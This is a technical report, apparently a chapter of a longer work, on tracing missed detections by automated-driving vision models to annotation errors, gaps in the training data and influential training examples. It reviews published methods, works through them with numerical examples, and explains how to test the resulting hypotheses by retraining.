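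On BDD100k with simulated errors, the method reached an F1 score of 57 percent with a detector trained on the original labels and 36 percent with one trained on corrupted labels. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged labels that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong labels that the method flags). The 36 percent score is more relevant to an investigator, who has only the suspect dataset to train on.

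Schubert and colleagues also reviewed the top 200 proposals on several datasets with real errors. On KITTI, 47.5 percent of the proposals were right, and on BDD100k, 15.5 percent were. Of the 96 errors they found in KITTI, 75 were boxes that marked no visible object. Typically, the object had disappeared behind something, such as a bus, but kept its box for several frames. None of the 96 was a missing box. On a company's own images of car parts, where the reviewers looked only for missing labels, 97 percent of the proposals were right.

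### Consistency over time and between sensors

A reviewer can tell little from a single image, but driving data comes in sequences from several sensors. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes Fixy, an early system that uses this additional data. A user specifies a few measurable features, such as an object's volume and speed, and Fixy learns from existing labels which values are usual for each class.

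To find objects that annotators missed altogether, Fixy links the predictions of a lidar-based detector from frame to frame into tracks. It drops every track that contains a human label, then ranks the rest by how plausible they are. Kang and colleagues give the example of an unlabelled truck that the detector finds in two frames, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and a speed of 2 metres per second. If the learned distributions give these values 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the track's score is

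(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) ÷ 3 = −1.17

A false alarm that changes size wildly between frames would get a much lower score, so the truck comes higher on the reviewer's list.

Reviewers checked the ten tracks that Fixy ranked highest in scenes from a public Lyft dataset, and 69 percent were real omissions. A hand-written consistency rule reached 39 percent when the reviewers took its results in order of the detector's confidence. On the researchers' internal data, Fixy reached 76 percent and the rule 71 percent. The Lyft figures cover only scenes in which the team found errors, so precision over a whole dataset would be lower. To measure recall, the team searched one 15-second internal scene exhaustively and found 24 missing tracks. Fixy's top ten results for each class included 18 of them.

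Processing such a scene takes less than five seconds, so nearly all the work is in the human review. Fixy found, for example, an unlabelled motorcycle that was close to the vehicle and visible for less than a second, which the organisation's own auditors had missed.

### Learning from simulated errors

More recently, researchers have trained models specifically to recognise wrong labels. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) take a dataset, assume its labels are correct, and corrupt about a fifth of them by deleting an object, changing its class or adding one that isn't there. They then train a model to mark the corrupted places, giving it the image, the corrupted labels, an ordinary reference model's prediction, and a map of where the labels and prediction differ. They do not simulate shifted outlines, so the model is not trained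 to detect those.

The model found 96 percent of simulated errors in Cityscapes, and 40 percent of its proposals were right. On 459 real errors in the same dataset, it found 70 percent, but only 6.6 percent of its proposals were right, so reviewers would have to check about 15 proposals for each error they find.

Both figures for real errors are uncertain. The list of 459 came from reviewing the proposals of this method and one other, so it omits errors that both missed, and true recall is probably lower than 70 percent. Precision may be higher than reported, because a correct proposal counts as a mistake if the error is not on the list. Even so, the drop is too large to ignore. Real errors tend to occur at ambiguous edges and in crowded scenes, where models and annotators disagree for many reasons, whereas a car whose label was randomly deleted is easy to notice.

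### How many real errors the searches find

With the 2026 re-annotation, Penquitt and colleagues could compare several methods more fairly by testing them against the same large set of real errors. In this table, the number of proposals per error is the inverse of the precision they report.

| Method | KITTI: errors found | KITTI: proposals to check per error | Cityscapes: errors found | Cityscapes: proposals to check per error |
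|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every unmatched detection | 99.99% | 56 | 99.6% | 67 |
| Start with the most confident | 62% | 1.8 | 44% | 3.6 |
| MetaDetect | 16% | 2.0 | 34% | 4.1 |
| ObjectLab | 34% | 2.4 | 39% | 4.2 |
| Loss inspection | 25% | 4.7 | 41% | 5.3 |

Sorting by confidence alone did best. The comparison is not entirely even, because loss inspection needs a two-stage detector and so ran on a different model from the others, and because the team adapted ObjectLab, which normally scores whole images. When only clear errors counted, MetaDetect did better than confidence sorting on KITTI, finding 48 percent of them with about 2.8 proposals per error.

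Eleven annotators together needed about 18 seconds to judge one KITTI box. At that rate, finding an error takes about 33 seconds of human time with confidence sorting and 87 seconds with loss inspection. Checking every unmatched detection would take about 17 minutes per error, which may be acceptable if the search is limited to the few hundred images most relevant to a crash.

*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, covers correction as well as detection. The team re-annotated the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images. Among those at least 25 pixels high and outside the "don't care" regions, they found 228 missing pedestrians and 156 with badly placed boxes, compared with 896 original labels. Their lowest estimate, which leaves out doubtful cases, is that 18 percent of pedestrians had missing or badly placed labels in the original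 data.

Reviewers saw only the boxes that a detector proposed, so they could not find a pedestrian whom both the annotator and the detector had missed. In one comparison with 330 known errors, one detector proposed boxes for at most 186 of them and another for at most 260, no matter how many proposals the reviewers checked. When the team also counted smaller pedestrians, up to 66 percent of the errors remained undetected.

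In the same experiment, low-quality checks added more errors than they removed. In the quickest check, 11 people judged whether a box contained a pedestrian. This took 38 seconds of their combined time and introduced several hundred new errors. In a better check, which took 78 seconds, people answered separately whether the object was a human and what the person was doing, with extra answers collected where they disagreed.

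Chance is part of the explanation. If 60 percent of all annotators would call a shape a pedestrian, a majority of 11 randomly chosen annotators will still reject it about 25 percent of the time, but a majority of 33 will do so only about 12 percent of the time. It therefore makes sense to collect the extra answers on disputed boxes, since a clear pedestrian gets the same verdict from either group.

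### Errors that the model has learned

All of these searches have the same weakness as the high-loss check that Gopinath and colleagues' interviewee described. A model that has learned a systematic error tends to predict the faulty labels, and its loss can even be higher on correct labels than on faulty ones.

Suppose annotators left out 80 percent of half-hidden stop signs, and the detector has learned to give such signs a score of 0.2. An omitted sign then has a loss of −ln 0.8 = 0.22, while a correctly labelled one has a loss of −ln 0.2 = 1.61. Ranking the labels by loss therefore puts the correct ones first in line for review. The reviewer confirms that they are right and may conclude that the dataset is sound. Schubert and colleagues prove that loss separates right labels from wrong ones for a well-fitted classifier, but their proof assumes that errors occur at random and that the correct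 label remains the most likely one, neither of which holds for these signs.

Training on simulated errors may not avoid the problem. Removing the camera image from the input of the 2025 team's model slightly improved its performance on simulated errors in Cityscapes. This suggests that the model works mainly by comparing the labels with the reference model's prediction. A reference model trained on the faulty labels may well reproduce their errors.

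A better search needs a source of information independent of the suspect labels, such as a detector trained on other data, as in the confidence sorting above, or a lidar track that shows an object where the image has no box. Engineers can also ask new annotators to label images that share the suspected property, such as half-hidden signs in rain, without seeing the old labels. Relabeling does not fix errors caused by a faulty guideline, so someone also has to compare the guideline with the dataset requirement it was meant to implement.

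### Wrong labels in the test set

Annotation errors in test data mislead engineers about how well a detector works, without changing the detector itself. Suppose a test set shows 1,000 stop signs, 100 of them half hidden, and the annotators labelled all the clear signs but only 20 of the half-hidden ones. The detector finds 891 of the clear signs and 20 of the half-hidden ones, four of which have labels. Its measured detection rate is 895 out of 920, or 97.3 percent, which would satisfy the 95 percent in Hawkins's first safety requirement. Its true rate is 911 out of 1,000, or 91.1 percent, which would not. The test also counts the 16 correct detections of unlabelled signs as false alarms.

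KITTI provides a real but extreme example. RT-DETR, a detector trained on the original KITTI labels, had an average precision of 78.5 percent against the original test labels and 27.3 percent against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector not trained on those labels, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 percent. The new labels therefore reversed the ranking of these two detectors and would have reversed a developer's choice between them, although Penquitt and colleagues describe the ranking of detectors as largely stable across their datasets. The "don't care" regions probably account for much of the gap, but they may not account for all of it, because RT-DETR's score fell from 80.2 to 44.4 percent even for large objects.

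A safety case that cites a detection rate therefore also needs evidence that the test labels are accurate. If investigators correct the labels after an incident, they should retest the old detector on the corrected labels before evaluating a new one. Otherwise they may mistake the effect of the corrections for a difference between the detectors.

### A wrong label near a failure

Suppose a detector misses a half-hidden stop sign in heavy rain, and engineers search the most similar training images and find several in which such a sign has no bounding box. The missing boxes could explain the failure, but finding them does not show that they caused it.

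Images that are hard for a detector are often hard for annotators too. If annotators mislabelled 30 percent of half-hidden signs in rain, an engineer who examines ten such images has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one wrong label, even if the detector missed the sign only because rain had blurred it. Finding wrong labels near the failure is therefore little evidence that they caused it, unless they are more common there than around similar signs that the detector found.

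Even a higher rate of label errors would not show that they caused the misses. The detectors that Schubert and colleagues trained lost only a few points with a fifth of their labels corrupted, so a handful of bad boxes may have made no difference. Influence scores, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, can help engineers decide which labels to examine first. To find out whether the labels mattered, engineers would have to correct them, retrain the detector with everything else unchanged, and test it on other half-hidden signs in rain. If it still misses as many signs, the cause may be poor visibility or a shortage of such images, which relabelling cannot fix.

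## Collection gaps and how they are found

A detector may miss half-hidden stop signs in heavy rain because its training set has hardly any pictures of them. Such a shortage is a collection gap only if the stated ODD includes the condition and the training data has too few examples of it for the detector to meet its requirements there. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a finite dataset always differs from the open world, so a difference alone is not enough to establish a gap.

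A dataset may have gaps even if it matches the frequencies on the road. Wheelchair users are much rarer than walking pedestrians, and a dataset that reproduces this ratio may have too few wheelchair users for reliable detection. Abrecht and colleagues note that a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a common one.

### Four kinds of gap

| Gap | Stop-sign example | What a count of the images shows |
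|---|---|---|
| Never specified | Nobody listed snow sticking to the sign as a condition | Nothing, because there is no label to count |
| Specified but not collected | The ODD includes heavy rain, but the company recorded only in dry months | Zero |
| Collected but too rare | Twelve images show half-hidden signs in heavy rain | A low number, but not how many would be enough |
| Present only in misleading combinations | Every sign in heavy rain appears at night | Normal totals for rain and for daylight |

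A condition that nobody specified can also appear after the dataset is finished. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which many detection datasets lack because the dataset makers did not foresee them. A detector trained on such a dataset would generally classify scooter riders as pedestrians.

Misleading combinations of conditions are easy to overlook because each condition appears somewhere in the dataset. If heavy rain occurs only in night images, the detector may learn to find wet signs by how they reflect headlights. That cue is missing by day, so the detector may miss a sign in daytime rain even though it was trained on many images of rain and many of daylight.

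### Counting conditions and combinations

Coverage analysis uses metadata, such as the weather, the time of day and how much of each object is visible, to compare a dataset with the ODD. Hawkins sketches a table of counts for the stop-sign dataset, with a column for each level of rain, fog and glare. The table has no columns for combinations, so it would not show whether all the rain images came from night drives.

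Counting every combination quickly becomes impractical. The six features in the stop-sign requirements, with three or four levels each, give 1,728 combinations. Ten images of each combination would mean 17,280 images for one class of sign and 743,040 for all 43 classes, about 14 times the size of the German dataset. A seventh feature with four levels would quadruple these numbers.

Many combinations are also very rare. Suppose 2 percent of stop signs on the vehicle's routes are in heavy rain, 5 percent are half hidden and 20 percent are in the dark. If these conditions are independent, one sign in 5,000 meets all three. A fleet would have to pass about 250,000 signs to record 50 examples.

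Pairwise coverage is easier to achieve, because it only requires every level of each feature to appear at least once with every level of each other feature. The six features have 183 such pairs, and each image covers 15 of them, so about 20 well-chosen images would be enough. This check would expose the lack of signs in daytime rain. But it can miss gaps that involve three features. A dataset with half-hidden signs in daytime rain, clear signs in rain at night, and half-hidden signs on dry nights covers all three pairs, even if it has no half-hidden signs in rain at night. Pairwise coverage also requires only one image of each pair, which may be too few for training.

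A high coverage score can also hide a condition that nobody listed. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) measured pairwise coverage for RailSem19, a dataset of scenes recorded from trains and trams, and found that it covered 712 of 714 pairs (99.7 percent). But the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy. When they added artificial fog to the test images, the mean IoU of a network that marks railway tracks fell from 57.7 to 43.9 percent. In a second experiment, artificial snow raised the share of missed stop signs from 3.3 to 32.6 percent.

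These drops are good evidence that the networks perform poorly with the added fog and snow, but weaker evidence of a gap in the training data, because fog and snow also hide part of the scene.

The metadata may itself be wrong. People rarely label clothing or lighting for every object, so Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to add these labels in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. From 60 samples per attribute, they estimated that 81 percent of the pedestrians CLIP tagged as brightly clothed in BDD100k were tagged correctly, but that CLIP tagged only 30 percent of all brightly clothed pedestrians. If it tags 1,000, the true number is about 1,000 × 0.81 ÷ 0.30 = 2,700. An apparent shortage of brightly clothed pedestrians might therefore be mostly due to missing tags.

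### Grouping the failures by metadata

Engineers can also start from the detector's errors and look for what they have in common. They run the detector on labelled test images and search for weak slices, which are groups of objects that share a property and have a high error rate. The shared property must be something other than the error itself, because a group made up of all missed signs has an error rate of 100 percent but doesn't help explain why the detector missed them.

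Gannamaneni and colleagues search all single attributes and pairs of attributes with SliceLine, an existing algorithm that gives each slice S a score:

score(S) = α · (e_S − e_D) ÷ e_D − (1 − α) · (n_D − n_S) ÷ n_S

Here e_S and e_D are the error rates in the slice and the whole dataset, and n_S and n_D are the numbers of objects in each. The first term rewards a high error rate, and the second penalises small slices. They set α to 0.95, so the error rate is weighted much more heavily than size.

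One test of the method used a pedestrian detector on BDD100k and left out the smallest pedestrians, because size would otherwise have dominated the results. The average error rate was 5.7 percent. One slice contained 14 percent of the pedestrians and had an error rate of 22.1 percent, which gives a score of about 2.4. A larger slice, with 34 percent of the pedestrians and an error rate of 12.6 percent, scores only 1.1. On Cityscapes, a segmentation network had an error rate of 1.5 percent on average and 10.5 percent in its worst reported slice. The Cityscapes figures include training images, so errors on new images may well be more common.

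Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recur in the descriptions of the weak slices. Many BDD100k scenes are at night and many Cityscapes scenes are grey, so poor contrast is a plausible explanation. More pictures of pedestrians like those in the weak slices might help, but the slices alone can't establish that.

Wrong tags usually make a weak slice look stronger than it is, because they mix in objects that don't belong. Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore estimate the true error rate of a slice as

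(e_tag · p_no + e_no · (p_tag − 1)) ÷ (p_tag + p_no − 1)

where e_tag and e_no are the error rates for tagged and untagged objects, and p_tag and p_no are the shares of each group that CLIP classified correctly. Suppose a detector misses 20 percent of the signs tagged as half hidden and 6 percent of the others, with p_tag at 0.70 and p_no at 0.95. The corrected miss rate for half-hidden signs is (0.190 − 0.018) ÷ 0.65, or about 26 percent.

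The correction assumes that the detector's errors don't depend on whether the tag is right. This is doubtful for blurred or distant objects, which can confuse both the detector and the model that assigns the tags. On a set of celebrity portraits with reliable metadata, a network often failed to recognise people in hats as people. For women in hats, the correction raised the estimated error rate from 38 to 61 percent, closer to the true 69. It overestimated the rate for people in hats without beards, giving 69 percent when the true rate was 51.

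### Grouping the failures by learned features

A search through metadata can find only weaknesses that the metadata describes. Other methods group images by learned features, which are lists of numbers that a trained network calculates from each image. Each group contains images that the network represents similarly.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, link each validation image to its ten nearest neighbours in feature space. They then choose a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each image to maximise

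Σ wᵢℓᵢ + λ · Σ Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

where ℓᵢ is the detector's loss on image i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is one of i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The first term favours images with high loss, and the second favours images that resemble one another. A limit on the total weight keeps the slice small, typically to between 1 and 5 percent of the images.

They trained a detector on BDD100k, found one slice for pedestrians and another for traffic lights in the validation data, and measured the detector's performance on both slices using separate test images. Average precision was 53.8 percent in the pedestrian slice, compared with 71.4 overall, and 57.3 percent in the traffic-light slice, compared with 69.2. The sample images they show from both slices are all night scenes. When they instead picked the images with the highest loss, they saw hardly any common pattern.

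They also tested the method on image classifiers with weaknesses that researchers had planted. On average, 61 percent of the ten highest-ranked images belonged to the planted slice when the cause was a rare subclass, but only 47 percent did when it was a misleading combination of attributes. This suggests that misleading combinations are harder to find from the failures too. The figure was also 61 percent when the cause was wrong labels, so a weak slice may come from annotation errors. Engineers should therefore check its labels before they send out a recording vehicle.

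Once the images are grouped, the next step is to name what each group shares, which *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) automates. It subtracts the average features of each class, so that the groups reflect the surroundings more than the object, and then asks a vision-language model to describe a collage of each group in five ranked words. Such descriptions can be too vague to act on. When Gannamaneni and colleagues tried Domino, an older method, on the celebrity portraits, its top slice contained 64 percent of all the misses and its descriptions were generic. Engineers should compare any proposed name with the signs that the detector found, because "at night" explains little if most of those signs were also at night.

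*GH-ESD* (2025) argues that methods for object detectors must also consider individual objects and their spatial relations, such as a sign being behind a parked van, and that grouping by features or preset attributes does not capture these well. *VISLIX* (2025) partly addresses this by combining features of the object with features of a surrounding region twice as large. It then groups missed and false detections into dense clusters and discards isolated ones as noise. This makes sense in a search for systematic weaknesses, but it may discard the miss that caused a crash.

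### Chance and difficulty

A search that examines many slices will find some that look weak by chance. *HiBug2* (2025) reports between 2,014 and 4,808 error slices for each of four detectors on KITTI, too many for a team to investigate individually.

Suppose a detector misses 5 percent of stop signs regardless of conditions, and engineers examine 2,000 slices of 50 signs each. Each slice has about a 1.2 percent chance of containing seven or more misses, so the engineers should expect about 24 slices with a miss rate of at least 14 percent, nearly three times the average, even though the detector has no systematic weakness.

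One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted probability of a false alarm by the number of slices. With 2,000 slices and an overall limit of 5 percent, the limit for each slice is 0.0025 percent, so a slice is flagged only if it has at least 12 misses out of 50. A slice with a real weakness and a miss rate of 15 percent would usually have fewer.

New data makes the test less demanding. If the engineers pick one slice, write down its definition and then collect 50 new signs that fit it, six misses are enough to meet the 5 percent limit. If they test ten slices this way, each needs eight misses. The new signs should come from other drives and places, and several frames of the same sign should count as one.

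Even a weakness that recurs on fresh data may be due to the difficulty of the task. In *HiBug2*, the worst-performing tenth of slices overlapped by 86 percent on average between the four detectors, compared with 31 percent between three image classifiers. The paper concludes that the detectors' failures probably stem from inherent difficulty. But if the detectors were trained on the same images, a shared gap in those images could produce the same overlap. Comparing detectors trained on different data would be more informative.

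### Distance from the training data

Engineers can also ask how unlike the training data a missed sign was. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, define a corner case in these terms. An input x with label y is a corner case if its probability under the training data is close to zero:

P_train(x, y) ≈ 0

They contrast this with lists of scenarios that people find unusual. One such list includes traffic jams, although some automated driving systems operate only in traffic jams. Under their definition, a condition stops being a corner case once the training data covers it.

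A semantic corner case is an unfamiliar object in an otherwise familiar scene, such as an unknown animal on the road. In a covariate corner case, the objects are familiar but the whole image looks different, for example because of fog. A stop sign in daytime rain could be a covariate corner case for a detector whose training images show rain only at night.

Nobody knows the true probability of an image, so engineers use distance in feature space as a substitute. For covariate cases, one of the methods that Schmidt and colleagues use works as follows:

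1. Run every training image through the first part of the network and average the resulting features over the image, which leaves one list of numbers per image.
2. Calculate the same list for the new image.
3. Find its 50th-nearest neighbour among the training images and take the squared distance to it.

The other method fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the training features and calculates the mixture's density at the new image's features. Schmidt and colleagues tested both methods using Cityscapes, which has no bad weather, as the training data. They measured how well the scores separated ordinary Cityscapes images from others, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Both methods scored 99.9 on ACDC, a dataset of real fog, rain, snow and night scenes, and about 85 on Cityscapes images with artificial fog. ACDC also differs from Cityscapes in its camera and locations,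 so the weather alone probably doesn't explain the higher score.

A distant input does not always cause a failure. ACDC and the other datasets were easy to tell apart from Cityscapes, but this does not measure how many objects a detector misses in them. The fog experiment suggests some connection. From the lightest to the densest of three fog levels, the separation score rose from 68 to 98.5, while the mean IoU of one network fell from 75.8 to 68.5 percent. Three levels of one kind of change are weak evidence that distance predicts failures in general.

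An input can be close to the training data and still be unsafe. A stop sign of 40 by 40 pixels fills less than 0.2 percent of a 1280 by 720 image, so averaging features over the whole image almost erases it. A half-hidden sign on an ordinary street can therefore seem very close to the training data. Measuring only the features around the sign would help, but the detector may still fail because the nearest training images have wrong labels or the sign is too faint for any detector to find.

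People's sense of what is unusual is also an unreliable guide. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) ran YOLOv5, a widely used detector, on BDD100k images. They learned "fuzzy" rules, which allow partial membership in a group, to link the detector's misses to weather, scene, time of day, brightness and contrast. Of the ten groups of conditions the method found, it classed two as unreliable, one typified by a clear night and the other by an overcast day, both on a city street. It classed a group typified by a snowy city street in daytime as reliable. Salvi and colleagues did not measure how close the groups were to YOLOv5's training data, so the two unreliable groups may not have been close to it.

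The groups were also a poor guide to individual misses. Salvi and colleagues excluded the two unreliable groups from the ODD and used the rules to monitor the detector on new images from the remaining conditions. The detector still missed an object in about 40 percent of those images, and the monitor flagged only about 4 percent of the images with a miss. It flagged none of the misses that they counted as hazardous for a vehicle approaching a stopped car. An investigator therefore can't rule out a data defect just because the detector missed a sign in "reliable" conditions.

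Distance is most useful for comparing missed signs with similar signs that the detector found. If the missed signs are consistently farther from the training data, a collection gap becomes more likely. If the distances are about the same, poor visibility or wrong labels deserve more attention.

### Testing a suspected gap

Counts, slices and distances can point to a gap, but engineers need to add the missing data to find out whether it makes a difference. Influence scores cannot replace this test because they rank only images that are already in the training set.

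Retraining with more pictures of half-hidden signs in heavy rain is not sufficient by itself. The detector might improve simply because it has more data, or because the new training run happened to go better. The test therefore needs a comparison:

1. Retrain the detector on the original data several times with different random seeds, to see how much the results vary.
2. Add, say, 200 real images of half-hidden stop signs in heavy rain and retrain with the same settings and seeds.
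3. In separate runs, add 200 unrelated images instead, with labels of the same quality.
4. Compare the miss rates on half-hidden signs in heavy rain from places that none of the training images show, and check that the detector has not become worse elsewhere.

Yu and colleagues ran this kind of test on two image classification tasks, recognising blond hair in portraits and illness in chest X-rays. They added either images that matched the weak slices they had found or the same number of random images, and retrained three times. The table shows accuracy in the worst group, as defined by the datasets' own attributes.

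| Training data | Portraits | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| With random images added | 42.4% | 50.0% |
| With matching images added | 59.8% | 70.1% |

On the X-rays, matching images raised accuracy by 29.8 points and random images raised it by 9.7, so the advantage of matching was 20.1 points. Without the random runs, Yu and colleagues would have overestimated that advantage by about half. On the portraits, average accuracy rose only from 95.3 to 95.4 percent, so measuring the average alone would have missed the improvement. Neither task involves driving or finding objects in a scene, so the size of the gains may differ for a stop-sign detector.

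The choice of unrelated images depends on the suspected gap. If the training data seems to lack half-hidden stop signs in heavy rain, random driving scenes are a weak comparison, because the matching images also add 200 stop signs. Images of clearly visible stop signs in dry weather would control for the added signs. If the suspected problem is that all the rain images were taken at night, engineers can add signs in daytime rain in one set of runs and signs in night-time rain in the other. An improvement only in the daytime runs would indicate that the missing combination of daylight and rain matters, rather than the total number of rain images.

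If the matching and unrelated images help equally, the dataset may simply be too small. If neither helps, the signs may be too hard to see, the network may be too limited, or 200 images may be too few. Repeating the test with different numbers of images can show whether the miss rate is still falling as more are added.

A clear advantage for the matching images shows that more such data helps, but wrong labels could still be part of the cause. In the earlier example, annotators had labelled only ten of the 60 half-hidden signs in heavy rain. Adding 200 correctly labelled signs would raise the labelled share from 17 to 81 percent, and the detector would probably find many more such signs, even if correctly labelling the original 60 would have been enough. Engineers should therefore correct the existing labels and retrain before they conclude that the company collected too few images.

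## Estimating which training examples produced an error

Retraining a detector without certain images is the most direct test of whether they caused a miss, but no company can do this 52,000 times to test every image in its dataset. Training data attribution methods predict the results of such tests, usually from a few training runs. They score each training example by its estimated effect on one chosen output, so engineers can examine the highest-scoring examples first.

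### What the scores estimate

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, define the target in terms of weights. Each training example i has a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss during training, and in ordinary training every weight is 1. The function f(w) is the loss on one chosen input, such as the image with the missed stop sign, after training with the weights w. The effect of removing example i is then

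Δᵢ = f(wᵢ = 0, all other weights 1) − f(all weights 1)

A negative Δᵢ means the detector would have done better on the missed sign without example i, while a positive Δᵢ means the example helped. Setting a weight to 2 has the same effect as including the example twice. To represent a corrected label, engineers set the weight of the old version to 0 and add the new version with a weight of 1.

A lower loss doesn't always turn a miss into a detection. If a correction raises the sign's confidence score s from 0.2 to 0.4, the classification loss −ln s falls from 1.61 to 0.92, but a threshold such as SMIRK's 0.448 would still discard the box.

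The definition also leaves open which retrained model to compare with. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that training twice on the same data can give different models because the starting parameters and batches vary. Most methods therefore predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix all the random choices and ask how one specific model would have behaved. An investigator who wants to know why the deployed detector missed a sign needs the answer for that model, while an engineer planning a repair needs the average because the repaired detector will come from a new training run.

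### Deriving the influence function

The influence function, the oldest of these methods, comes from statistics. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang revived interest in it for deep learning in 2017, with practical algorithms that avoid retraining.

Let z₁ to zₙ be the training examples, each an image with its labels, and let z* be the failing image with its correct label. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ; zᵢ). The estimate then takes five steps:

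1. Give one training example z a small extra weight ε. The best parameters, θ̂(ε), now minimise L(θ) + ε · ℓ(θ; z).
2. At a minimum, the slope in every direction is zero, so ∇L(θ̂(ε)) + ε · ∇ℓ(θ̂(ε); z) = 0.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to 0. The result is H · (dθ̂/dε) + g = 0, so dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹g. Here g is the gradient of the loss on z, a list with one slope per parameter. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of L, which describes how sharply the average loss curves.
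4. Multiply by g*, the gradient of the loss on the failing image. That loss changes at the rate −g* · H⁻¹g as ε grows.
5. Each example has a weight of 1/n in L, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The estimated change in the failing image's loss is therefore (1/n) · g* · H⁻¹g.

For a corrected label, the same reasoning gives (1/n) · g* · H⁻¹(g_old − g_new), where g_old and g_new are the example's gradients before and after the correction.

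*PAD* (Xu, Guo et al., 2026) uses this derivation to value driving scenes and lists its assumptions: the losses have smooth second derivatives, training has reached a point where the slope is zero, and H has an inverse. The last two often fail for neural networks, because developers usually stop training before the slope reaches zero and many combinations of parameters barely affect the loss.

### An example with two parameters

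For example, a model might give each sign the score s = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and have the loss ½(s − y)². The input x₁ is 1 for anything red and sign-shaped, and x₂ is 1 if part of it is hidden. The training data has ten stop signs. Six are clear, with x = (1, 0) and the label y = 1. Four are half hidden, with x = (1, 1). Annotators labelled two of these (y = 1) and overlooked the other two (y = 0).

The best fit is θ̂ = (1, −0.5), which gives clear signs a score of 1 and half-hidden signs a score of 0.5. Suppose the vehicle then meets another half-hidden sign, for which the correct label is 1. The loss is ½ · 0.5² = 0.125, and its gradient g* is (−0.5, −0.5). For an overlooked training sign, the gradient g is (0.5, 0.5). The Hessian has the rows (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4), so H⁻¹g = (0, 1.25). The estimated effect of removing one overlooked sign is

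(1/10) · (−0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 1.25) = −0.0625

The model is small enough to refit exactly, so we can compare each estimate with the truth.

| Change to the training data | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one overlooked half-hidden sign | −0.063 | −0.069 |
| Correct the label of one overlooked sign | −0.125 | −0.094 |
| Remove one labelled half-hidden sign | +0.063 | +0.097 |
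| Remove one clear sign | 0 | 0 |

The estimates have the right sign and put the four changes in the right order, but the amounts are inaccurate because the method extends a straight line from the current fit, while the true loss follows a curve. With thousands of similar examples, removing one changes the fit much less, so this inaccuracy shrinks.

### Tracing gradients through training

Influence functions use only a model's final parameters. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) criticises them for leaving out how each example changed the model during training. TracIn, introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), tracks those changes.

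When the training program takes a step of size η on example z, the parameters move by −η∇ℓ(θ; z). This lowers the loss on the failing image by about η∇ℓ(θ; z) · ∇ℓ(θ; z*). TracIn adds up these amounts. Since calculating them at every step would be expensive, it normally uses a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

TracIn(z, z*) = Σ η_c · ∇ℓ(θ_c; z) · ∇ℓ(θ_c; z*), summed over the checkpoints c

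A positive score means that training on z helped with the failing image. *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) describes the score as a measure of what the example actually contributed during training, rather than a prediction of what would happen without it.

The two kinds of credit can differ, as the ten signs show. Suppose training starts from θ = (0, 0) with η = 0.1. A first step on a clear sign lowers the loss on the failing half-hidden sign by about 0.1, because the model learns to classify red, sign-shaped objects as stop signs. TracIn therefore credits the clear sign, although removing it would change nothing, since five others have the same effect. At this first checkpoint, the overlooked signs have a TracIn score of zero, because the model's output for them is already 0, which matches their labels. At the final parameters, they score −0.05 and the clear signs score zero. An engineer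 who used only the first checkpoint would miss the overlooked signs.

SMIRK's detector trained on about 111,000 images, so scoring them all at ten checkpoints would take about 1.1 million gradients, roughly as many as training computed in ten passes through the data. TracIn doesn't require training to have reached a minimum, but *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that TracIn's theory assumes plain gradient descent without momentum, a common technique that carries part of each step over into the next. The 2020 paper also leaves several choices to human judgement, including which checkpoints, layers and parts of the loss to use.

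Unusual examples can have very large gradients and so dominate the ranking. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes a common remedy, which is to compare the directions of the two gradients and ignore their lengths. However, engineers often look for wrong labels by measuring each example's influence on itself, and *dattri* (2024), a software library for attribution, points out that the direction-only score cannot help there because every gradient points in the same direction as itself.

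### Random projections and fitted datamodels

The Hessian of a network with 7.5 million parameters, like SMIRK's detector, has about 56 trillion entries and would fill about 225 terabytes. TRAK avoids this by multiplying each gradient by the same random matrix, which compresses it to perhaps a few thousand values while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. SMIRK's 111,000 training gradients would take about 3.3 terabytes in full, but less than 2 gigabytes at 4,096 values each.

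*Measuring Fine-Grained Relatedness in Multitask Learning via Data Attribution* (2025) describes TRAK as a variant of the influence function with three additions: the random projection, averaging over several trained models, and setting small scores to zero. Xu and colleagues use a simplified version. If φᵢ is the compressed gradient of training example i and φ* that of the failing image, the helpfulness score is

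φ* · G⁻¹φᵢ, with G = (1/N) · Σ φⱼφⱼᵀ + λI

The matrix G, calculated from N training gradients, replaces the Hessian. Adding λI, where λ is a small number and I is the identity matrix, ensures that G has an inverse. The method still assumes that the model responds almost linearly to small changes in its parameters. Averaging over k models multiplies the number of gradient calculations by k. *TRAK* (2023) found that checkpoints from a single training run can replace separately trained models.

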